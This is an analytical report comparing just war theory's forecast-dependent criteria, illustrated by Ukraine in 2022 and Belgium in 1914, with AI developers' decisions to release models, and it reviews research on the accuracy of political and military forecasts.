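# Should unreliable forecasts of consequences count in decisions to go to war or to release an AI system?

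## The two decisions and the criteria applied to them

A go or no-go decision, such as whether to go to war, is a choice between starting a large, hard-to-reverse course of action and holding back. People who make such decisions usually rely on forecasts, which are often wrong. Writers in just war theory, the main Western tradition of moral thought about war, have long argued about what to do when forecasts are unreliable, because several of the theory's conditions for going to war depend on predicting whether the war will succeed, whether it will do more harm than good, and whether something milder would work instead. Some want governments to satisfy those conditions anyway, while others would give the conditions less weight or drop them.

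Companies that develop advanced AI systems face a similar problem each time they consider releasing a new model, because they cannot estimate well what people will do with it. The just war writers and AI researchers discussed below do not compare the two decisions. This report proposes the analogy, which may well fail in places.

### Kyiv, February 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three weeks earlier, General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, had told members of Congress in closed briefings that such an invasion could take Kyiv within 72 hours and kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers. Fox News, in *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*, attributed the figures to several congressional sources. Some German ministers seem to have been even more pessimistic. Braun (2024), in *Just War and Likelihood of Success*,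 recounts a meeting just after the invasion at which, by the Ukrainian ambassador's account, the finance minister Christian Lindner told him "You have a few hours" and saw no sense in sending weapons. Foreign leaders offered to help President Volodymyr Zelenskyy leave the country, but he stayed and Ukraine fought.

Kyiv did not fall, but Zelenskyy could not have known that when he chose to fight. Braun points out that on a strict reading of just war theory, where a war must meet every condition in full, the expectation that Kyiv would fall within days makes Ukraine's self-defence unjustifiable. Most people find that hard to accept, and Braun treats it as a reason to reconsider the condition that rules it out.

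Intuitions about hopeless defence differ. Joustra (2024), in *Making Sense of "Likelihood of Success" in the Just War Tradition*, discusses the Netherlands in the Second World War, where the army held out for days and the later resistance had almost no chance unless the Allies landed in force. He is the son of Dutch immigrants, and remarks that his family would object to calling the resistance unjust. Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *The Ethics of War. Part II*, lean the other way on Norway in 1940, suggesting that if its leaders had understood that defence was hopeless, it would have been wrong to send large numbers of their own soldiers to fight, however just the cause.

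### A model ready for release

The AI decision has no single date because companies face it repeatedly. A developer has trained a new model and tested what it can do. Whether to release it depends on what happens once other people have it, which the tests do not measure directly.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved problems with the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, describes one way a model could cause harm. Criminal groups with moderate resources use it to harvest the email addresses of small and medium-sized firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages, then attack the firms with ransomware. The model reduces the expertise and time each step takes, so attacks may become more frequent and more successful. This harm is hard to quantify because a developer would need to know how many such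 groups exist, how much the model helps them, and what they could have done with their existing tools. The survey describes the available frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do varies with how people prompt it and what software they connect it to.

Deployment means making a model available for use, either externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to the developer's own staff only. Evaluations are tests of a model's abilities and behaviour. Uplift is the improvement in someone's ability to do a task that comes from using a model, and marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what would have happened without it. Both can be small even when the total harm is large. A new model adds little marginal risk, for example, if ransomware groups could carry out equally devastating attacks with a rival's model.

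Mitigations are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm. Most leading developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting.

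In the standard procedure that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the developer estimates the risk and compares it with criteria it fixed beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds mitigations and estimates again. Release can go ahead once the estimated risk is acceptable, so the decision depends on the quality of the estimate.

### The six criteria

Jus ad bellum, literally "right to war", is the part of just war theory that says when resort to war is justified. (Separate rules, jus in bello, govern how the fighting is done.) Begby and colleagues give the six criteria that most accounts list:

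1. Just cause: the state is responding to a wrong serious enough to warrant war. Self-defence against invasion is the standard example.
2. Legitimate authority: only a body entitled to start a war may start one. Medieval writers meant to stop feudal lords from waging private wars; today most people take the criterion to mean that the decision belongs to governments.
3. Right intention: the state fights to put the wrong right, and does not use it as a pretext for, say, ousting a trade rival.
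4. Proportionality: the relevant expected harms of the war as a whole do not outweigh the relevant expected goods.
5. Likelihood of success: the state has a reasonable chance of achieving the war's just aims.
6. Last resort: no less harmful alternative would achieve the aim well enough.

The number of criteria varies slightly. The historian James Turner Johnson, for example, lists seven because he counts the aim of peace separately, while Braun includes it in right intention.

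Braun also follows Johnson in dividing the criteria into two groups. Legitimate authority, just cause and right intention are deontological, from the Greek for duty, because they concern whether the state has the right standing, grounds and purpose. Proportionality, likelihood of success and last resort are prudential, and a government has to make predictions to apply them. The division has a historical basis, since Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose summary shaped the later tradition, named only the three deontological criteria. Braun thinks Aquinas dealt with consequences under right intention, since a ruler who sincerely aims at a just peace has to consider whether the war will bring one.

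Writers use "prudential" in at least two senses. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars*, uses it for a criterion that a government should consider but need not satisfy. In the division above, it means only that a criterion depends on forecasts, regardless of how binding the criterion should be. A criterion can be prudential in one sense but not the other. For example, the philosopher Helen Frowe, as Neilsen reports her view, holds that a reasonable chance of success is a strict moral requirement, but that requirement still depends on a forecast.

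Ukraine had little difficulty meeting the deontological criteria, because its elected government was defending its territory against invasion. Likelihood of success was harder to establish. That also made proportionality harder to judge, because a war that achieves nothing has very little benefit to weigh against its deaths. Milley's briefing was relevant to both criteria, since the 72-hour figure was a forecast about success and the casualty figures were a forecast of the war's harm.

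An AI developer does not apply these six criteria, but some of them have rough counterparts in its decision to release a model. Weighing the model's expected benefits against its marginal risk resembles proportionality. Checking whether a narrower release would deliver most of the benefit resembles last resort. The question of who may expose the public to a risk resembles legitimate authority. Just cause fits badly, because a company that releases a product is not usually responding to a wrong someone else has committed. Arguments about war that rely heavily on just cause therefore may not carry over to AI releases.

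### Who decides, and what counts as going ahead

Governments decide whether to go to war. Braun stresses that those responsible for the common good of a political community must apply the criteria and define what success would mean. Several governments may be making decisions based on the same forecast at once. While Ukraine was choosing whether to resist, Germany and the United States were choosing whether to help. Merchant and Lee (2022), in *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion*, report Senator Angus King's complaint that with a better prediction the US could have done more to assist Ukraine earlier. A pessimistic forecast can therefore become somewhat more accurate by discouraging the help that would have proved it wrong.

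The developer mostly decides whether to release an AI system, though regulators have some say. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, requires developers to give their reasons for going ahead, and to halt deployment or recall a model if they cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But AI developers largely choose their own limits, whereas in US aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The small firms in the ransomware example have no part in the choice.

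"Go" meant armed resistance for Ukraine and means deployment for an AI developer. "No-go" is harder to define, because in both cases holding back has consequences that decision-makers must also predict. Neilsen argues that surrender does not guarantee peace, since an occupier may go on killing people who never fought back. A company that withholds a model gives up whatever good it would have done, and a competitor may release a similar one a few months later.

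A government also has intermediate options, such as sanctions, further negotiation, or limited strikes in place of a full campaign. It can keep fighting after losing its capital. The Hill's *US officials concerned Kyiv could fall to Russia within days* reports a former senior US intelligence official's view that an insurgency might follow the fall of Kyiv. A government can also fight for less than total victory. Early in the war, Zelenskyy called a return to the lines of 24 February a victory, but he later insisted on recovering all of Ukraine's territory.

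The intermediate options for AI are more orderly. A developer can release a model to a gradually growing group of users, limit access to people it has approved, or host the model so that users reach it only through the developer's servers. The most open option is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. These options differ greatly in how reversible they are. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Hosted release is therefore a weaker example of a go or no-go decision than war is, though withdrawing the model does not undo harm that users have already caused.

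### Four ways a forecast can fail

A forecast is unreliable if its source's errors are large, biased or impossible to check. This definition covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another, so it helps to separate four of them.

Random error makes forecasts miss in both directions, without a pattern. It has many causes in war, and Begby and colleagues mention how charismatic a country's leaders are and what else is occupying the world's attention. Over hundreds of similar decisions, these misses would roughly cancel out, but no government fights hundreds of wars, so this is little comfort to the people in any one war.

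Systematic bias means that the errors tend to go in one direction. Merchant and Lee report that Sue Gordon, a former principal deputy director of US national intelligence, suggested after the invasion that analysts may have relied too much on counting Russia's military and cyber tools. Such a method will tend to overrate the better-equipped side. Bias is in one respect the easiest fault to deal with, because anyone who knows its direction and rough size can correct for it, but the direction is often clear only afterwards.

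Sometimes the experts disagree, and the person deciding has no single forecast to trust or distrust. General Scott Berrier, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spoke of "different inputs from different organizations" on Ukraine's will to fight, according to Firstpost, in *US intelligence official admits to have misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia*. Picking the forecaster with the better record can mislead. In the winter before the war, American and British agencies correctly expected an invasion, but European services did not believe them. The American and British agencies also wrongly took a swift Russian takeover for granted, as the Taipei Times recounts in *THE PHONE CALL* (2026).

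Some outcomes have not occurred to anyone, so no one has assigned them a probability that could be corrected. Ziosi and colleagues raise this problem against safety cases, which cannot rule out unknown risks and so may create a false sense of safety. Real examples tend to be harder to classify. Russia's army had low morale and lacked a corps of experienced sergeants, and a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Merchant and Lee's news agency that analysts knew about all of it. These weaknesses compounded one another and overwhelmed the Russians. That could be considered either an outcome nobody thought of or a known risk that analysts underrated.

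### Four responses

The simplest policy is to treat the forecast as reliable and the criterion as binding. According to Neilsen, Frowe and other "revisionists" arrive at this policy. They hold war to the same moral standards as violence between individuals and conclude that a state should not fight a defensive war it will very probably lose. People who think the forecasts are too unreliable to be given that much weight have four alternatives.

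They can ignore the forecast. Morkevičius, a political scientist at Colgate University, argues that it may be time to abandon the likelihood-of-success criterion, partly because so little is known about what determines how wars end. Neilsen raises the same possibility.

Johnson ranks a war's prospects of success below the other criteria. Braun adapts this position, arguing that poor prospects make a war less justifiable but do not by themselves make a war of national survival unjustified. Braun gives poor prospects more weight in a war of choice, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

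Decision-makers can discount a forecast by giving it less weight. In an invented example, officials put Ukraine's chance of success at 5 per cent, and a minister would have guessed 40 per cent without hearing from them. If the minister gives both estimates equal weight, the average is 22.5 per cent. If the minister gives the officials' forecast no weight, the estimate returns to 40 per cent, which must still pass the test of a reasonable chance of success. Dropping the test, as Morkevičius suggests, is a different step because the decision would no longer depend on the estimated chance.

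Decision-makers can also demand stronger evidence before acting. In Begby and colleagues' summary, the Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) held that a state may use force to help an ally only when success is "prudently assured", but that a state under invasion must meet a much lower standard. The European code of practice similarly requires developers to include a safety margin, an allowance for uncertainty, when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

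Whether any of these responses favours caution or boldness depends on what the forecasts predict and, to a large extent, on which option needs justifying. In February 2022 the forecasts were pessimistic, so ignoring them favoured fighting, while demanding stronger evidence of success before fighting would have favoured surrender. Ignoring a company's forecast about its new model removes a reason to release it if the company predicts little harm, and a reason to hold it back if the company predicts serious harm.

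Three questions remain. Does a forecast's unreliability justify discounting it, and does the answer depend on the kind of failure? Are just cause, right intention and legitimate authority really exempt from the objection, given that a government that strikes first to stop an imminent attack is also acting on a prediction? And if unreliable forecasts should count for less in decisions about war, should they also count for less when a company decides whether to release an AI model?

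## What the tests of success, proportionality and last resort ask a government to predict

The tests of success, proportionality and last resort require different forecasts, some much harder to make than others. A general staff may be able to estimate fairly well whether its army will hold a city but have no idea whether sanctions would persuade the invader to leave. Each test also depends on choices that are not predictions, such as what to count as winning, and a government can change the verdict by changing those choices even if every forecast stays the same.

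### What counts as success

To apply the likelihood-of-success criterion, a government must state the war's just aims, estimate the probability that fighting will achieve them, and decide how high a probability counts as a reasonable chance. Zelenskyy's later definition of victory was more ambitious than his earlier one, so it would have needed a separate estimate, presumably a much lower one.

In August 1914 Germany demanded free passage for its troops through Belgium. At the Crown Council someone asked the Belgian chief of staff whether the army could halt them without help. He said no, because it was being reorganised and had no heavy guns. The government had a reliable forecast, and it chose to fight anyway. McInerney, in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, estimates that Belgian resistance delayed the Germans by two days and that there were 5,000 civilian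 casualties in August alone. If success means stopping the invasion, Belgium failed the test of success and its leaders knew it. Yet most commentators think they were entitled to fight.

McInerney blames the way success is defined. He says most just war theorists count a defensive war as successful only if it averts or reduces the threat already under way. He argues that a country certain to lose can still defend others, either by destroying so much equipment that the invader cannot attack again, or by showing that invasions bring heavy losses. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks weak states have sometimes fought to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue and gives Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union in 1939 as evidence.

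This allows for Belgium's decision to fight, but it requires a much harder forecast. The chief of staff could count divisions and guns, but nobody in Brussels could know how many later invasions the defence would prevent. McInerney's historical evidence is mostly about aggressors who underestimated a defender's will to fight, as Argentina did before it occupied the Falklands in 1982. This evidence supports the claim that perceived will matters, but gives less support to the claim that one country's doomed defence changes what another government does years later. Belgium's defence did not prevent Germany from invading it again in 1940.

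A losing side might achieve things other than deterrence. *Worse Things Than Losing* (2024), an essay on underdogs in war, warns that strategists who put likelihood of success ahead of the primary criteria will overlook many possible limited successes.

### How likely victory must be

Cajetan, an Italian cardinal and theologian who died in 1534, required a ruler to be morally certain of winning. Moral certainty is roughly confidence that falls short of proof but leaves a sensible person with no practical doubt. Later writers report that Francisco Suárez, in section IV of his *On War*, answered that this rule would bar weaker rulers from war, since they can never be certain of beating a stronger one.

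That answer is strongest for a country under attack. A ruler who wants to punish a neighbour can wait, and in a chapter heading of *De iure belli ac pacis* (1939 edition), the Dutch jurist de Groot, better known as Grotius, advises anyone who is not much stronger than his opponent to refrain from exacting punishment. According to Faraco (2025), in *Francisco Suárez, Theory of War*, Suárez similarly thought defensive war always legitimate but wanted a careful look at the circumstances before an aggressive war, meaning one that a state starts to right a wrong. Buzar (2024), in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?*, would apply the success test except when a weaker state's overriding aim is to survive.

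In *Misunderstanding the "just cause" condition of just war doctrine*, an article about the war with Iran, Feser (2026) maintains that a government must be morally certain that its war meets the just war conditions. Some of his readers would apply that standard to just cause alone. Even applied to every condition, it is weaker than Cajetan's, because a government can be morally certain that it has a reasonable chance of winning without being certain that it will win. But it cannot be sure even of that chance if the officials who estimate it have often been badly wrong.

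Historians disagree about when the success test entered the just war tradition. Some credit Cajetan. Political Theology Network's *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War* reports that Rob McLaughlin attributes it to Suárez and to Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish Dominican of the early sixteenth century. Morkevičius (2024), in *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security of a Technical Principle*, calls it "a relative newcomer", and Neilsen associates it with modern conceptions of just war, where it appears beside last resort and proportionality. Some may be dating the first discussion of the chance of victory, and others its first listing as a condition. Suárez's own list, according to Faraco, had only three conditions: legitimate power, just cause, and due manner and proportion from the start of the war to victory.

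The other two tests may have older roots than Neilsen's account suggests. According to Faraco, Augustine, who died in 430, required that war be the only means left of answering a wrong. In his lectures on the law of war, *The Second Relectio*, Vitoria says that not every wrong is serious enough to fight over, which is an early form of proportionality.

### What goes on each side of the scale

Proportionality compares only the relevant goods and harms, and much of the philosophical dispute is about which ones are relevant. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka (2005) counts only the goods contained in the war's just causes. He rejects James Turner Johnson's view that every good and evil counts equally, because a war might lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, and that benefit could not help to justify killing anyone. *Proportionality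 And Just Cause* (2014) also excludes some goods, arguing that an aggressor's benefit from getting what it wrongly wants cannot offset its victims' losses.

Hurka also borrows a distinction from Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim. A sufficient just cause, such as resisting aggression or stopping genocide, can justify a war by itself. A contributing cause counts in a war's favour only once a sufficient cause exists. Hurka thinks most people would have opposed a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. But the Taliban's harbouring of terrorists was a sufficient cause, so the expected improvement in those women's lives could help to make the war proportionate.

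These restrictions leave a government with fewer things to predict, but some of the hardest remain, because Hurka includes deterring future aggression among his contributing causes. The restrictions also require a government to predict how a good will come about. After the Gulf War of 1991, it looked as if the coalition of Western and Arab states might help to settle the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Hurka would not have counted that settlement, because it would have resulted from assembling the coalition, not from freeing Kuwait.

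He finds no similar restriction on which harms count. Although a boost to the economy does not count in a war's favour, economic damage and the pain of the soldiers who fight both count against it. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that philosophers have neglected one of the most certain of these harms, the psychological injury to a state's own troops.

Harms that depend on someone else's wrongdoing are more difficult. By Hurka's account, coalition bombing in 1991 killed about 2,000 Iraqi civilians at first, and many more died later because it had wrecked water filtration plants. Some of the later victims would have lived if the Iraqi government had made repairs faster. Hurka rejects the idea that another party's wrongful choice always removes the attacker's responsibility, because that would have allowed NATO to fight for Czechoslovakia in 1968 even knowing that nuclear war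 would follow. He cannot decide among the less extreme views. The choice affects what the planners of a bombing campaign have to forecast. If every death counts, they must predict how quickly the enemy will repair its water supply. If they count only the deaths that would occur even if the enemy behaved as it should, they must work out what would happen if it did, which it may never do.

### Compared with what?

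The goods and harms of a war are measured against some alternative. Hurka compares war with doing nothing, meaning that the state carries on as it would have without a just cause. For the war in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he points out that Afghan civilian deaths should be compared with the number of Americans who would have died in later attacks if there had been no war. Nobody could observe that number. Many people instead hoped that the civilian deaths would stay below the 3,000 killed in the United States, but the war could not save people who were already dead.

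Not going to war also has consequences. After Iraq occupied Kuwait, staying out would not have restored the situation before the invasion, and letting Iraq keep some of its gains would have encouraged other aggressors. Hurka counts not encouraging them as a benefit of fighting.

Gregory Kavka, also writing about the Gulf War, proposed comparing a war with whatever the state would most probably have done otherwise. On that test, an invasion might look proportionate merely because the government would otherwise have bombed its neighbour's cities. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion*, argues that the baseline for comparison must contain a moral qualifier, which would presumably rule out such cases. The qualifier would also reduce a government's need to guess at its own future conduct, though the government would still have to predict everyone else's.

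### An example with numbers

Suppose that winning a war secures relevant goods worth 100 units, that losing secures none, and that fighting costs 30 units whatever the outcome. The figures are invented, and all of them are differences from not fighting. If *p* is the probability of winning, the expected good is 100 × *p*, and the war does more expected good than harm only when

100 × *p* > 30, which means *p* > 0.3.

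Suppose the value of winning is 100 and the harm of fighting is 30. With a forecast 10 per cent chance of success, the expected good is only 10, so the war is ruled out. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected good is 50 and the war is permitted. The required chance is the harm of fighting divided by the value of winning, so on this approach no single probability is "reasonable" for all wars. A 6 per cent chance would be enough if the harm were only 5, but if it were 95 the government would need something close to the certainty Cajetan required.

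Officials therefore need an accurate estimate of the cost as well as of *p*. If they can say only that the cost will be between 20 and 60, the required chance of success is between 20 and 60 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent may or may not be high enough. The cost may also depend on the result. If victory costs 20 and defeat costs 50, the required chance rises from 30 to about 38 per cent.

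The same calculation can include McInerney's argument about Belgium. Suppose that resisting deters later invasions whether or not it succeeds, and that this deterrence is worth 25 units. The war then needs only a 5 per cent chance of victory, so the forecast of 10 per cent is high enough. If deterrence is worth more than 30 units, the government may fight even when it is certain to lose. The case for war then depends entirely on the estimate of deterrence, which is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

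Moral weights can move the threshold just as far, so two governments that agree on every forecast could still reach opposite verdicts. The philosopher Douglas Lackey, whom Hurka cites, would allow a war for a just cause unless it does "a great deal more harm than good". If that permits harm up to twice the good, the required chance falls to 15 per cent. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, instead gives extra weight to the harms an act directly causes. If those harms count double, and all 30 units are caused directly, the required chance is 60 per cent.

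No real government has such units. Hurka sees no common value underlying political self-determination on one side and death and suffering on the other, and he thinks people can compare them only by direct intuition. Intuition gives a clear answer when an invader threatens to absorb a large democracy, but a much less clear one when the dispute is over a sparsely inhabited territory like the Falklands. The arithmetic still helps show which estimates a decision depends on.

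### What the alternatives would have done

The political theorist Michael Walzer objected that no government could ever satisfy the last-resort criterion if it is read literally, because there is always another diplomatic note or UN resolution to try. Hurka agrees and drops the literal reading. He thinks a government should assess each alternative as it assesses the war, by the relevant good it might do, how likely it is to do that good, the harm it would cause, and any further harm that would follow if it failed. War is permissible only if its net result is better than that of every alternative. The alternatives must pursue the same just causes, so the Gulf War was not wrong merely because the money might have done more good as development aid to Africa.

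In the example, a war with a 50 per cent chance of success has an expected net value of 20. Suppose sanctions would do 5 units of harm and have a 40 per cent chance of securing the same goods. Their expected net value is 35, so the government should try them first, even though the war is proportionate. Now suppose the invader would use the delay to dig in, adding 30 units of harm if the sanctions failed. Since they have a 60 per cent chance of failing, their expected net value falls by 18, to 17. War is now the better option, although the forecast for the war itself has not changed.

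The evidence is often weakest on whether an invader's government will give way under sanctions. That depends on what a few people in the government are willing to put up with, and they have good reason to hide it. To predict whether a war would succeed, a defence ministry can at least compare armies.

### Judging by the facts or by the evidence

Hurka notes that each proportionality test has an objective version, which uses the war's actual effects, and a subjective version, which uses its likely effects on the evidence available to the people deciding. A war can pass one version and fail the other. If a government fights on sound evidence of a 10 per cent chance of victory and wins, producing a benefit of 100 and a harm of 30, the war was objectively proportionate but subjectively disproportionate. If it fights on sound evidence of a 50 per cent chance and loses, the war was subjectively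 proportionate but objectively disproportionate.

The dispute over unreliable forecasts concerns the subjective version, because nobody knows a war's results when deciding whether to start it. Some philosophers would drop the objective version because they think it is unreasonable to require leaders to know how a war will turn out. Keeping it does no harm if it is used to judge wars afterwards.

Hurka observes that even in hindsight, the objective version needs estimates of what the rejected alternatives would have done and how great an evil the war prevented. We now know that Kyiv did not fall in three days, but we still do not know how many Ukrainians would have died under an occupation that met no resistance.

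The subjective version leaves open whose evidence counts. Zelenskyy presumably knew more than Milley about the Ukrainian army's willingness to fight, so the war could have been proportionate on the evidence in Kyiv but disproportionate on the evidence in Washington. The evidence also includes forecasters' past records. If a service that has repeatedly underrated defenders puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, the chance on all the evidence is not necessarily 10 per cent.

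### One test or three

In the numerical example, the chance of success is one term in the proportionality calculation, and the last-resort test repeats that calculation for the alternatives. Hurka concludes that a properly formulated proportionality test can incorporate both. Uwe Steinhoff, in *The Ethics of War and the Force of Law* (2020), goes further and drops success, last resort and legitimate authority as redundant, keeping only just cause, right intention and proportionality. If they are right, abolishing the success test, as Morkevičius suggests, would still leave governments having to estimate the chance of success to judge proportionality.

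McInerney's doctoral thesis (2019), also titled *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, has a chapter denying that proportionality makes the success criterion redundant. In his article, he mentions two practical benefits of the criterion. It makes leaders face the harm their decision will cause, and it gives the public a measure for holding them to account after a failed war.

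The two tests can also give different answers. Suppose a war does 30 units of harm and has a 1 per cent chance of securing benefits worth 10,000 units. The expected benefit is 100, so the war is proportionate, yet hardly anyone would call 1 per cent a reasonable chance of success. A defender of the reduction can reply that the war is justified if the stakes are that high. But that verdict depends on a probability that no government could check. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected benefit is only 10 and the war is disproportionate. The history of war is too short and varied for a government to tell those two chances apart. Somebody who distrusts forecasts therefore has a reason to keep a minimum chance of success as a separate requirement, so that an enormous imagined benefit can't make up for a tiny, unverifiable probability.

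A similar argument supports keeping last resort. Even philosophers who accept that it reduces to proportionality in theory can want separate tests in practice, because any government can announce that its war is proportionate. A government will find it harder to avoid a specific question, such as why the United States and Britain did not give Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, more time in Iraq in 2003.

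McGraw (2024), in *From Likelihood of Success to Likely Consequences*, suggests replacing the "Likelihood of Success" test with a broader one, "Likely Consequences". He complains that the usual reading of the success test amounts to little more than the obvious advice not to go to war without much chance of winning, which does not help leaders who already think rationally about war. He holds that success means winning in the right way for the right end. Taken at face value, the new name covers what happens after a victory and what happens if the state does not fight.

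That would make the consequences of surrender harder to overlook, but it would also require more forecasting. Milley's reported figures for Ukraine covered the fall of Kyiv and the deaths of soldiers on both sides. To judge the likely consequences, a government would also have needed to estimate civilian deaths, conditions under Russian occupation, and what Russia would do next, both if Ukraine fought and if it surrendered.

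## How accurate forecasts of war have been

Forecasts of war are hard to grade, because governments fight few wars and officials often avoid giving numbers. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had roughly a 30 per cent chance of success but told him it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean something better. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the officer who wrote the chiefs' report later said they had expected readers to understand "not too good". The invasion failed, as most plans with a 30 per cent chance of success do, so the chiefs' estimate may have been sound.

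Psychologists have scored far more forecasts about politics in general, and some of those concern conflict.

### Political experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each seemed, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare the predictions with what happened, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred, and on discrimination, which is how well they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

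The average expert did only a little better than chance and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound. More sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, did better than the "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

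Tetlock rejects the popular conclusion that experts know no more than a chimpanzee throwing darts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called using the book to dismiss experts on Brexit "a somewhat dangerous misreading". The study also gave its experts little reason to try hard, because it had no public winners or losers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

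The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock's sample of questions suffered from severe selection. A test that leaves out all easy questions, such as whether Ireland or Pakistan is more likely to build a nuclear weapon, will underrate what experts know. It may still be the right test for a government, which does not need experts to answer easy questions.

### Skill over months, and sometimes over decades

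From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran tournaments in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

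IARPA graded the teams with the Brier score. In its simplest form, if *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(*f* − *x*)².

A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts over the first two years. It beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60 per cent. The top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, stayed accurate from year to year. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that the project's forecasters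 were about as little overconfident as weather forecasters are.

This is good evidence that people can forecast political events, but the 86.2 per cent figure probably overstates how accurate forecasts would be for anyone deciding on a war. It covers forecasts from every day a question was open, including late ones, when the answer may have been fairly clear. Mellers and colleagues found that how often people updated their forecasts was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy. A government can update its forecasts too, but its first estimate matters most, because its troops may already have crossed the border by the time it has a better one.

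Some of Tetlock's earlier forecasters also looked much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about secession and changes to national borders. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

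The researchers compared the forecasters with a base rate, which is how often the event occurred across all the cases. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat it, with an average Brier score of 0.034 (lower is better), against 0.057 for non-specialists. Beating this base rate is impressive because the researchers calculated it from what actually happened, which nobody could have known in 1988.

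The questions about border changes are more relevant to war, since the changes included those between Russia and Georgia and between Russia and Ukraine. Specialists and non-specialists both beat the base rate, but specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092). Errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as for nuclear proliferation. Both groups tended to underestimate how likely changes were, most clearly over the first five years.

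The samples were tiny, with only nine people counted as border specialists, and the researchers list many faults in the design. They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown, but a nuclear war would have erased it. A good record over 25 years may therefore be partly luck, because no such war happened.

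### Predicting who wins

Lindley and Schildkraut, who compiled a database of wars to test whether decisions to fight are rational, supply a base rate for victory. States that started wars won over 70 per cent of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. Somebody who knew nothing else about a war after 1945 could have predicted that the side that started it would fail to win, and would have been right about two times in three. (Failing to win is not the same as losing, since some wars end in stalemate.)

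A confident forecaster can easily do worse than one who always says 50 per cent. Suppose a third of the states that start wars win them. Always giving them a one-in-three chance of winning would produce an average Brier score of about 0.22, where lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent would produce 0.25. A forecaster who relied on the record from before 1900 and always said 70 per cent would average 0.36, and one who always said 90 per cent would average 0.54. Base rates are therefore useful but can go out of date, and a statesman in 1950 could not have known that the pre-1900 rate no longer held.

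The low rate of victory since 1945 does not by itself show that leaders who start wars are overconfident. A leader may start a war believing that the chance of winning is only one in three, if the possible gain is large enough compared with the expected losses.

Political scientists generally measure relative strength with the capability ratio, which compares the two sides' military and economic resources. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that this ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and clashes short of war. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it did better by an order of magnitude.

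An improvement ten times as large as a very small one may still be modest, and a method that predicts how border clashes end may not predict the result of a full-scale war. But the finding shows that some of the error came from how researchers combined the numbers, since the numbers had not changed. It also makes the capability ratio a poor basis for saying that a weaker country has no chance.

### Ukraine, part by part

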